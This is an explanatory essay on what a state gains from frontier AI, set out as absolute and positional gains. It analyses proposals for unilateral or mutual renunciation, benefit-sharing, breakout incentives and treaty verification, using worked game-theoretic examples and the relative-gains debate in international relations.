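# Absolute and Positional Gains in the Value of Frontier AI to a State

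## What a state gains from frontier AI, and the proposals to give it up

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. These systems write software, answer expert questions in medicine and science, prove mathematical theorems, find security flaws in computer networks and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Private companies build them, but governments treat the ability to do so as a national asset. Governments restrict exports of the chips needed for training, test rival states' models and discuss the technology at summits. Some researchers want states to stop building more capable systems, for some years or permanently, because they fear that a later generation could escape human control. A state considering this has to work out what it would lose. Some benefits of frontier AI are worth having whatever other states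 possess, while others depend on being ahead of them.

### Who builds it

As of December 2026, the leading AI developers are American. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has dozens of developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance. Many of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

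Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks the gap between American and Chinese models with an index that combines many tests into one score. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so that it can compare models that took different tests. By this measure, from 2023 until the data end in December 2025, every frontier model came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

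Government testers have since measured the gap. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model from June performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead may have collapsed.

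The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) showed in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that how much the US lead shrank depends on the index used. Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On Epoch AI's index, the preliminary figure was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

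Both figures measure how long ago the US frontier was where the Chinese frontier is now. A leader considering stopping needs to know instead how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched in April 2026, around March 2027, a lag of 11 months with a range of about nine to 14. The projection only extends past trends, and the score for Mythos Preview is an estimate.

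Reports from the autumn disagree about how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, a record low, but a percentage of a score does not convert into months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, citing US export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases but expects to take 12 or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. A lag of roughly four to nine months seems a fair estimate for December 2026, though the upper end is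 more a forecast than a measurement.

### Absolute and positional gains

An absolute gain is a benefit whose value to a state does not depend on what other states have. For example, if an AI system lets a clinic read a scan for a tenth of the old cost, patients and taxpayers are better off by the same amount whether or not a rival state's clinics have the system too.

A positional gain comes from being ahead of another state and vanishes when the other draws level. A lead in cyber operations is one example. In July 2026, British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network, a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most cyber-capable US models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models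 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best US models managed to run code of their own choosing on the target for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results are more useful for comparing the models than for predicting a real attack. If the next Chinese model also reached step 28.5, the American models would be as capable as before, but the United States would lose its lead because China could do as much to American networks as the United States could do to Chinese ones.

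The positional gains at issue are a military edge, coercive leverage and prestige. A military edge is an advantage over an adversary in weapons, intelligence, planning or cyber operations. Coercive leverage is the power to make another state comply by threatening to withhold something it cannot get elsewhere, such as advanced chips or access to the best models. Prestige is the standing a state has because others regard it as first.

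A state's absolute gains from frontier AI are higher productivity, better health and new scientific knowledge. The health gains include earlier diagnoses, better treatment and new drugs. Any country can use most of the scientific knowledge once it is published.

The same model can supply both positional and absolute gains. A system that finds flaws in software gives its owner an edge over an adversary, and it also lets the owner repair its own hospitals' computers, which is worth doing whatever the adversary has. A state can get some of the absolute gains without having its own frontier developer. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. A country with no AI industry but with the necessary chips can therefore run a model close to what the leaders offered a few months earlier.

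### Renunciation and benefit-sharing

Renunciation means giving up the development of frontier AI. It is unilateral if one state stops while its rivals continue, and mutual if rival states stop together, for a time or for good. Benefit-sharing means giving other states AI resources, access to AI systems or money earned from AI, and it could compensate a state that stops or never starts. Power-sharing means making transfers that would also change the balance of power between giver and receiver, such as control rights or unrestricted access to a model.

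Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out the main proposal for mutual renunciation in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and they expect it to last until researchers can make such systems safe, which could take decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China made a pact without enforcement elsewhere, they think it would hold until the next developer caught up, likely in a couple of years.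 They therefore want a coalition led by the United States and China that eventually includes nearly every state.

The draft regulates training by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in a training run, which measures how much computing went into the model.

| Computing used to train a new model | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Requires approval and monitoring |
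| Below 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low compared with the compute used to train recent models. Two near-frontier models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the ceiling.

A ceiling on computing would not be enough by itself, because better methods keep reducing the computing that a given capability requires. Scher and colleagues take the historical rate to be a factor of three a year. At that rate, a capability that requires 10^24 FLOP today would require less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then reach it without being monitored. The draft therefore also prohibits research that advances toward superintelligence or would undermine verification.

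To verify compliance, member states would locate existing AI chips and track new production. They would keep any concentration of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, in facilities open to inspectors. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt the offender's project.

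Under the proposed treaty, states and companies could still run existing models and build narrow systems for particular uses, such as self-driving cars. A signatory would thus keep the absolute gains from present models and forgo those that only later models would bring. But Scher and colleagues warn that the rules would have to cover use as well as training once a system exists that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, or that could automate much of AI research. Models have become far more capable since November 2025, so such a treaty might have to permit less today than its drafters envisaged.

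They concede that the agreement would forgo beneficial capabilities, an absolute loss, and give up the American lead, a positional one. They suggest offering reluctant states inducements such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which is a form of benefit-sharing, and keeping economic sanctions in reserve.

They also acknowledge that preserving present benefits can make the agreement less safe. If the chips remain in service, a signatory could use them for a breakout, which means resuming forbidden development, secretly or openly, to get ahead of those who still comply. Without the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. But the existing models also run on these chips, so dismantling the chips would destroy much of the absolute gain that the draft tries to preserve.

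Most proposals for broad limits on frontier AI envisage an eventual end to them, because the limits forgo benefits. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start would set the conditions for raising the ceiling. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This roughly matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that signatories could respond if an outsider began to build. Finke adds that the incentives to sign may be sensitive to the gap between the leading state and the next one, which he assumes is about seven months. If Kimi K3 is a guide, the gap may be smaller, and the leader would then have less of a lead to give up.

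### Where diplomacy stands

No treaty renouncing frontier AI exists. The United States instead has voluntary commitments from companies. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes one set of these, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). These measures affect how a company builds frontier AI but do not stop the company from building it.

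The United States and China have discussed AI more than they have agreed on it. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, talked about guardrails for AI earlier in 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). At a summit in Washington in late September, they agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), and to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue's name is misleading because "super intelligence" is the White House's term for AI in general, which the White House said both leaders had adopted (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In China's account, Xi offered to continue the dialogue and to prevent the misuse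 of AI jointly (summarized in Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Trump, meanwhile, was rejecting guardrails in public (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) noted in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

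None of these understandings limits what either state may build, so each keeps whatever it now gains from frontier AI, absolute or positional. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would change that. A government weighing it would need to find out which part of its loss other states could replace by sharing AI or the money earned from it, and which part would disappear because its rivals had stopped too.

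## The arithmetic of the split: one state giving up frontier AI, and all giving it up

### Positional goods and arms races

The idea that some gains depend on rank comes from economics. Fred Hirsch, a British economist, coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), a book about why economic growth had disappointed people in rich countries. He distinguished the material economy, where rising productivity keeps adding to the supply of goods such as food and clothing, from the positional economy, which consists of things that are "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or that get worse as more people use them. Growth gives more people the money to bid for positional goods but does not create more of them.

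Hirsch never gave a short definition of positional goods, but Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs one from his book: they are scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. Leading jobs are an example. Suppose ten candidates compete for three attractive jobs, and each spends another two years at university to improve their chances. Three still get the jobs and seven still do not, but all ten have given up the extra years. This waste was one of Hirsch's central points. Shaharit's essay on the book, *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016), has the usual image for this waste as its title.

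A lead in AI is a positional good in Fred Hirsch's sense, since only one state can be in front, but AI itself is not, because copying a trained model costs little. Donald Hirsch similarly observed in *Note Biografiche*, notes on his father's life and work, that knowledge in general can be the ultimate positional good where it confers power, but that any knowledge that can be reduced to data now travels around the world at no extra cost.

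The American economist Robert Frank later used the term a little differently, for a good whose value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind. As Tyssedal points out, a stretch of shore with access to the sea is positional by Hirsch's definition because nobody can make more of it, but not by Frank's, because people enjoy it without comparing it with anyone else's. First place in a ranking meets both definitions. Frank's suits weapons better, since a country can build more of them and their worth depends on what the enemy has.

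*Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) explains arms races by how countries compare themselves with their rivals. A country divides its resources between arms and domestic consumption. It compares itself with its rival in both, but the comparison matters more in arms, because a country that is less well armed can lose its independence, while consuming less may be uncomfortable. Each country therefore moves resources from consumption to arms. The moves offset each other, and both countries end up no safer and with less to consume. The paper argues that households do the same when they spend on houses at the expense of holidays.

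Suppose a country moves 10 units of money from consumption to arms, and so loses 10 in consumption whatever its rival does. Suppose also that each unit of advantage over the rival is worth 3 in arms and 1 in consumption. If the rival changes nothing, the country gains 30 from its lead in arms and loses 10 from falling behind in consumption. After subtracting the 10 it lost directly, it is 10 better off. But the rival has the same incentive, and once both have shifted the money, neither has an advantage and each is 10 worse off than at the start.

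Now let a unit of advantage be worth 3 in consumption as well. By moving, the country would gain 30 and lose 30 in relative position, and the outright loss of 10 would remain, so it stays put. This is Frank's point that countries equally sensitive to comparison in both domains would have no arms race, because the penalty for lower relative consumption would exactly offset the attraction of having more arms. A race therefore requires countries to care more about rank in one domain than in another.

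Frank (2008), in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, considered job applicants who buy expensive suits for their interviews. When they all spend more, each has the same chance of getting the job as before, so they might all agree that some collective restraint would be useful. If they agreed to dress cheaply, they would save money without hurting their chances. Two countries that agree to limit arms are in much the same situation, because they can spend the money on consumption instead.

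Frontier AI fits this pattern only in part. It supplies both something like the arms and much of the consumption, so a state that gives it up for a truce loses both. If states cared equally about their relative position in everything, they would have no reason to race for first place, but they would still develop AI for its absolute gains.

### A worked example

Suppose that developing frontier AI brings each of two equally placed states an absolute gain of 60, after costs. Ending ahead of the rival is worth a further 40, and ending behind is worth −40. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers are illustrative, and the proportions between them matter more than their sizes. Each state has an even chance of ending ahead, so the expected value of position is zero and racing is worth 60 to each.

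A state that gives up frontier AI while the other continues forgoes the gain of 60 and is certain to end behind. Its total is −40, which is 100 less than it could expect from racing. If both give it up, neither gains the 60 and neither is ahead, so each has 0, which is 60 less than from racing.

| What happens | Absolute gain | Position | Total for this state | Compared with racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
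| Both states develop | 60 | 0 on average | 60 | – |
| This state renounces alone | 0 | −40 | −40 | −100 |
| This state renounces alone and the rival shares 80% of the absolute gain | 48 | −40 | 8 | −52 |
| Both states renounce | 0 | 0 | 0 | −60 |
| This state develops alone | 60 | +40 | 100 | +40 |

The same result holds for other numbers. Let *A* be the absolute gain, *W* the value of ending ahead, *L* the loss from ending behind and *p* a state's chance of ending ahead.

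- Renouncing alone costs the state *A* + *p*(*W* + *L*).
- Renouncing together costs it *A* + *pW* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

The difference is *L*, or 40 in the example. If all states stop together, each avoids the harm of being behind but still gives up *A*, which appears in full in both expressions. A state's patients still go without the drugs that a later AI system would have helped to find, however many rivals also stop.

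Benefit-sharing does the reverse, making up for lost absolute gain but not for lost position. If one state renounces and the other passes on 80 percent of the absolute gain, the renouncer receives 48 but loses 40 in position, which leaves it with 8. That is 52 less than it would have had by racing, and 40 of the 52 is lost position. Even if the other state shared all of the absolute gain, the renouncer would still be 40 short.

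If the developing state paid the remaining 40 in money, neither state would gain from the bargain, even if sharing the technology cost nothing. The developing state's position has improved by 40, from zero on average to a certain +40. Paying the renouncer 40 for its lost position uses up that whole gain and leaves the developing state with 60, which it could have had by racing. The renouncer also ends up with 60, so the two states would need some other reason to make the deal.

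The example also assumes that the state giving up frontier AI falls behind at once, whereas a leader that stops would incur the −40 only after a delay, whose length depends on how its rival makes progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a pause between two rival powers, in which the follower starts six months behind and advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's discoveries. When the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to pick up, so it needs more than six months to catch up. Gan takes a catch-up time of 12 months from an outside scenario and infers from it that 81 percent of the follower's early progress comes from the leader. In a variant where the follower relies on its own research from the start, it catches up in six months or less.

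### The shared cost of racing

So far the two states have no reason to stop, even together, because racing is worth 60 and stopping is worth 0. Game theorists call a game Deadlock when, as here, each player prefers both racing to both holding back. According to notes on Kenneth Oye's *Explaining cooperation under anarchy*, an article on how states cooperate without a world government, the concept of cooperation does not apply to such games.

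The table leaves out the harm that the race does to both states whoever wins, and the case for mutual renunciation rests on that harm. The main candidate is the loss of human control that Scher and colleagues fear, and another is a war set off by the race. If the harm to each state is *r*, racing is worth 60 − *r* to each, and two equal states prefer mutual renunciation only if *r* exceeds 60. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly found that adding shared existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

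Positional gains no longer appear in this condition. Two equal states deciding whether to stop together have to weigh the shared danger against the absolute gains, however much a lead is worth to them. The fear of falling behind a rival is a good reason not to stop alone and to insist on verification, but it is not a reason to prefer a race to an agreement that the other side keeps.

Suppose a catastrophe would leave each state at −900. If the chance of catastrophe is *q*, racing is worth 60(1 − *q*) − 900*q*, which is negative (*r* > 60) once *q* exceeds 6.25 percent. This threshold depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe is. It rises to about 17 percent if the catastrophe would leave each state at −300, and falls to about 0.6 percent at −9,900. Governments that agree on the chance of catastrophe can therefore still disagree about whether to stop, because they may differ on how bad it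 would be.

Anything that replaces part of the absolute gain lowers the value that *r* must exceed. If each state keeps half of the gain through existing models, narrow systems or shared benefits, mutual renunciation is worth 30 and *r* need only exceed 30. However, there may not be enough benefits to share once every frontier developer has stopped.

The loss also depends on how long a state gives up frontier AI. It loses the full 60 if it gives up frontier AI for good, but a two-year pause only delays the gains. Some published models make agreement look easier than the example does because they study pauses and assume that states lose very little by pausing. In Gan's main example, a pausing state loses 0.2 units while an actively developing one loses 0.8, and the pausing state keeps all the value that a racing state would have if it survived. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further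 in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assuming that two states which both pause still reach superintelligence, only safely, and that the leader keeps its original chance of getting there first. Neither state loses any absolute gain, so a smaller danger is enough to justify the pause. These assumptions may be reasonable for a moratorium of a few years, but they are much less so for the decades that Scher and colleagues think their halt could last.

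### Whether position cancels

Positional gains cancel out across the two states by definition, because one state's lead is the other's lag. Status among people works the same way. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, states that status cannot increase on average. But each government decides by its own total, and no one in particular is responsible for the combined total.

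Suppose one state has a 70 percent chance of ending ahead. Its expected positional gain from racing is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 40 = +16, and its rival's is −16. Racing is worth 76 to the leader and 44 to the laggard, and each gives up that amount if both stop and the lead disappears entirely. The total given up is 120, the same as between equals, but the leader gives up more of it.

This leader would want to stop only if the shared cost *r* exceeded 76, whereas the laggard would want to stop once it exceeded 44. If *r* is 70, racing is worth 6 to the leader and −26 to the laggard, so the leader refuses an agreement to stop that would leave the pair 20 better off in total. The laggard could pay the leader to agree, and any payment between 6 and 26 would leave both better off than racing.

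Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of chips with built-in means of verifying agreements, also suggest that a laggard could offer the leader concessions. They think that, given plausible values, even a state with an 80 percent chance of winning might join an agreement without any. With their own illustrative values, however, such a state would do slightly better by racing. They set cooperation at 1, winning at 1.5, losing and catastrophe at 0, and the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, which makes racing worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.08 to the leader. The leader would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 percent, or if the laggard added a concession worth a little over 0.08. The laggard would still be much better off after making that concession, because racing is worth only 0.27 to it.

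An agreement can also favour the leader without any payment if it preserves the existing lead. The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves existing models in use, so the state with the best models at signing would stay ahead. Suppose this frozen lead is worth +10 to the leader and −10 to the laggard. By stopping together, the leader forgoes 66 and the laggard 54, so at an *r* of 70 the leader agrees without being paid. If the frozen lead were worth 16, the same as the lead the leader expected from racing, each state would forgo 60. The positional gains and losses would then cancel for each state separately, as they do between equals.

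This gives states a reason to bargain over the terms of a freeze. A state that is behind has reason to ask for rules that shrink the lead, such as access to the leader's existing models, and each unit it gains this way adds the same amount to what the leader gives up.

Stopping AI development does not abolish rank, either. Tyssedal makes a comparable point about education, against philosophers who argue that reducing the schooling of the best educated benefits everyone below them. If ten candidates compete for three attractive jobs, bringing them all down to the same level creates no fourth job. Employers would choose by some other test, which might favour the same three people. States that gave up frontier AI would still compete for influence, with nuclear weapons, conventional forces, industry and the AI they already had. A state that is strong in these other respects loses less position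 by stopping than the example suggests, while one that was counting on AI to make up for its weakness elsewhere loses more.

The example also assumes that leading helps as much as falling behind hurts. Frank's account of arms races gives some reason to doubt this, since inferior arms can lose a country its independence and superior arms seldom bring a benefit of that size. If ending ahead is worth only 20 and ending behind is worth −60, then at even odds each state can expect to lose 20 in position by racing, which makes the race worth 40 instead of 60. Each state then loses only 40 if both stop, because it gives up the absolute gain of 60 but avoids the expected positional loss of 20. Even a moderate leader avoids an expected positional loss when both stop, as long as its chance of ending the race ahead is below 75 percent.

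If the values are reversed, to 60 for ending ahead and −20 for ending behind, racing is worth 80. If the states stopped together, each would lose its absolute gain and another 20. A government that expects the first superintelligence to bring lasting dominance may see its situation this way, and it would take a larger shared danger to change its mind.

A state that renounces frontier AI alone loses 100 in each of these cases between equal states, because the difference in value between ending ahead and ending behind is always 80. How states weigh gains against losses therefore affects what they lose under an agreement much more than what they lose by renouncing alone.

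### The reward for breakout

Once both states have stopped, either could gain 100 by developing alone, 60 in absolute terms and 40 from being ahead of the other. In the race, the same effort brought only 60 on average. The agreement spares a state the positional loss it would suffer by stopping alone, but it adds a positional gain to what the state could win by cheating. No promise fully removes that temptation. Oye (1985) observes in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that states cannot hand over ultimate control of their conduct to a higher authority, so they cannot guarantee that they will keep their word.

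Gan ranks each state's outcomes in the same order as the example when *r* is between 60 and 100. An unanswered breakout is best at 3.2, followed by a mutual pause at 2.5, a race at 1.0 and waiting while the rival advances at 0.6. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by advancing whatever the other does, although both prefer a mutual pause to a race. The pause depends on the chance that a cheater will be caught. If the compliant state discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets the race payoff instead of the payoff for an unanswered breakout.

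In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive. The threshold is higher in the worked example. Let *r* be 80, so that a race is worth −20, and suppose that the danger comes from the haste of two competing programmes, so that a lone developer escapes it. Compliance is worth 0, an undiscovered breakout 100 and a discovered one −20. Cheating is then unattractive only when the chance of discovery exceeds five in six, or 83 percent. The two figures differ mainly because a complying state gives up its whole absolute gain in the worked example but almost nothing in Gan's.

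Benefit-sharing can therefore help sustain an agreement, even though it leaves the positional part of the prize unchanged. If complying states receive half of the absolute gain and a cheater forfeits that share, compliance is worth 30, and the chance of discovery required to deter cheating falls from 83 to 58 percent.

Deterrence in this sense is a modest standard, because it only requires that cheating be a poor bet. At Gan's threshold, a state that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68 percent of the time. A government that regards a rival's breakout as a mortal threat would want that success rate to be far lower, and it would have to pay for more monitoring.

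The threat to restart also has to be credible. If a race is worth −20 and being left behind is worth −40, the betrayed state would rather race, so its rival should expect a response. But if *r* exceeds 100, a race is worth less than −40, and the betrayed state would do better to accept second place. Gan finds the same problem when he replaces his illustrative risks with those of the scenario behind his model, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At the start of the pause, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible after about six months, when safety research done during the pause has made a race safer.

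A very large danger can also favour the agreement, if a lone developer is as likely to cause a catastrophe as two racing ones. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes this assumption. It sets the value of a world in which nobody builds superintelligence at zero and calculates when a state would prefer that world to building it alone. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the state prefers that nobody builds it when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10 percent.

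The post's assumption fits the worked example, with 100 for developing alone and −900 for a catastrophe. Below a 6.25 percent chance of catastrophe, the states prefer to race. Between 6.25 and 10 percent, they prefer to stop together, but each would cheat if it could. Above 10 percent, neither wants to develop alone, so each will hold back if it is assured that the other will too. Game theorists call this last situation a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a rabbit if they doubt their partners. Governments may disagree about which range they are in. A state that believes the chance is 3 percent will think developing alone is worth the risk, while a rival that believes it is above 10 percent will not.

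A laggard has more to gain from a breakout than a leader does. If the lead is frozen at +10 for the leader and −10 for the laggard, a successful breakout raises the leader's total from 10 to 100, a gain of 90, and the laggard's from −10 to 100, a gain of 110. The laggard is therefore harder to keep in the agreement, although the leader is harder to bring in because it has more to lose by signing.

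Roussel and colleagues find a similar asymmetry. They calculate how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to the value of a safe win, for a state to keep pausing while its rival pauses. For a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give a threshold of about 0.55 for a leader with a 70 percent chance of winning, and about 2.6 for the laggard. The laggard's threshold is higher because hurrying may be its only way to get ahead, while the leader can expect to win anyway and would add little but danger by hurrying.

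Gan gives one reason to think this overstates the laggard's temptation, which is that its breakout may succeed only for a while. In his main scenario, a laggard that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and still reaches the most advanced stage first. The laggard's breakout is worth 40 only if a temporary lead can do lasting damage.

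The agreement becomes harder to sustain over time in any case. In Gan's model both states keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme launched later moves faster. A follower that started one at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, but one that started after two years would need less than six, even though its visible lag would be the same. The leader would have less time to notice and respond, so more monitoring would be needed. In his main example, after 18.9 months the cost of monitoring exceeds what the states gain from cooperating. That date depends on payoffs he chose for illustration, and halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8. If the leader could expect 55 percent of the control at stake in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from the pause and the agreement would hold only until month 10.8.

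The problem is worse between near equals. A follower that is six months behind but has the leader's computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Between states of equal capability, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. If any lead at all were decisive, no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. An agreement between equals can therefore hold only if a cheater needs a substantial lead to do harm. This is a reason for states not to wait until they are equal before signing. Waiting would make the sacrifice even, at 60 each, but it would leave less time to catch a cheater.

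### States outside the agreement

The sacrifice of 60 also depends on everyone who could develop frontier AI having stopped. Suppose two states renounce it and a third does not. Once the third overtakes them, each of the two has −40, the same as if it had renounced alone, even though both are still holding back.

If the outsider starts far behind, the loss comes late, and the signatories have time to persuade it, put pressure on it or resume their own work. Finke regards a challenge from an outsider as one of the most likely ways for an agreement to end. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may withdraw from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent. Finke thinks that the emergence of a non-signatory with a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories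 could well qualify as such a change. A ceiling on computing makes this more likely, because the outsider only has to reach the ceiling to roughly match the leading signatories. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, which is short for a treaty. In a sample of 86 international agreements, only 28 percent of the notice periods were as short or shorter.

The outsider's calculation also changes when the others stop. While they were racing, it could at most compete for first place, but now it can gain 100 by continuing. Compensating it for its whole absolute gain of 60 if it joined them would still leave it 40 short, and each further state that stops leaves it with one fewer competitor.

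## What theories and models of rivalry say about the value of position

A government may dislike a rival's lead in AI because it wants to be first, or because it expects the rival to use the lead against it. If it wants rank for its own sake, nothing short of equality will satisfy it while it is behind, but if it fears attack or coercion, the lead will matter less once those become harder. Scholars of international relations argued about this in the 1980s and 1990s in the relative-gains debate, which concerned how far states weigh their own gains against those of rivals.

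### Where the concern for position comes from

Both sides of the debate started from anarchy, the absence of a world government to enforce promises. Neoliberal institutionalists argued that states mostly pursue their own gains and that international institutions can help them cooperate anyway. Realists answered that a state may turn down a profitable deal if its partner would profit more. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that the institutionalists had misunderstood what anarchy does to states. A state with no protector risks destruction or enslavement, so it has to ask what its partner could later do with the larger share. He expressed the worth of a deal to a state as

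*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is the rival's gain and *k*, which is positive, is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them.

Suppose a trade deal would bring a state 10 and its partner 14, and *k* is the weight the state gives to the gap of 4 between them. If *k* is 2, the deal is worth 10 − (2 × 4) = 2 to the state, and it signs. If *k* is 3, the deal is worth 10 − (3 × 4) = −2, and the state refuses, although signing would make it 10 richer.

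The formula can also be written as an absolute gain plus a positional one, *V* + *k*(*V* − *W*). When both states gain the same amount, the positional term is zero however large *k* is. With *k* at two-thirds, the formula gives the same totals as the worked example of two equal states, except where the developing state shares 80 percent of the benefits. In that case the formula gives the renouncer 40 instead of 8, because sharing narrows the gap in gains and so also reduces the renouncer's positional loss. The 40 is closer to the truth if a state fears its rival's larger income, and the 8 is closer if it fears its rival's control of the better system.

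Grieco's reason for the formula is defensive, but the formula rewards a state for being ahead as much as it penalises it for being behind. A state with a *k* of 1 would give up one unit of its own gain to make its rival lose more than two. Fear of enslavement explains the penalty for being behind better than it explains this willingness to give up gains to hurt a rival.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern for position to the constraints they face, above all whether they can use force without losing too much. In this account, states that care only about their own gains can still worry when a rival gains more, because the gap affects what they can keep later.

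For example, take a state that owns 100 and considers the same deal, 10 for itself and 14 for its partner. If war would ruin the attacker, the partner's extra 4 does no harm, and the state signs and has 110. But if war would do the attacker little damage, and the extra 4 adds 15 percentage points to the chance that the partner attacks and takes everything, signing leaves the state with 93.5 on average, so it refuses. The state wants the same thing in both cases, and only the usefulness of force differs. Powell similarly presented many of the differences between the two schools as special cases of a single model.

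On this view, technology can change a government's *k*. A nuclear-armed state has little to fear from a rival's moderate lead in most fields, because it could still retaliate. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that automated systems able to locate a country's nuclear weapons or command network might let an adversary destroy its ability to strike back. Such a system would make force usable again, so a small lead in AI would be worth far more. An agreement that reliably ruled out this use could reduce the value of a lead, even if both states kept developing AI for everything else.

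Powell's account explains a military edge and coercive leverage better than it explains prestige, which a government can enjoy without any thought of war. Grieco made a more general complaint in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange with fellow political scientists Powell and Snidal. He called Powell's model constructive but said it ignored important additional sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Powell replied by discussing the uses of different assumptions about preferences and constraints.

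Grieco criticized Duncan Snidal more harshly, saying that his assumptions let him avoid the realist arguments instead of confronting them. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that the pursuit of relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states. But he found that it matters much less unless the states' absolute gains alone already put them in a Prisoner's Dilemma. His central result, for which he offered another proof in 1993, is that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, so it offers limited reassurance when two states lead the field. Neither Snidal nor Powell dismissed the realist concern, and both described their work as building on elements of each school.

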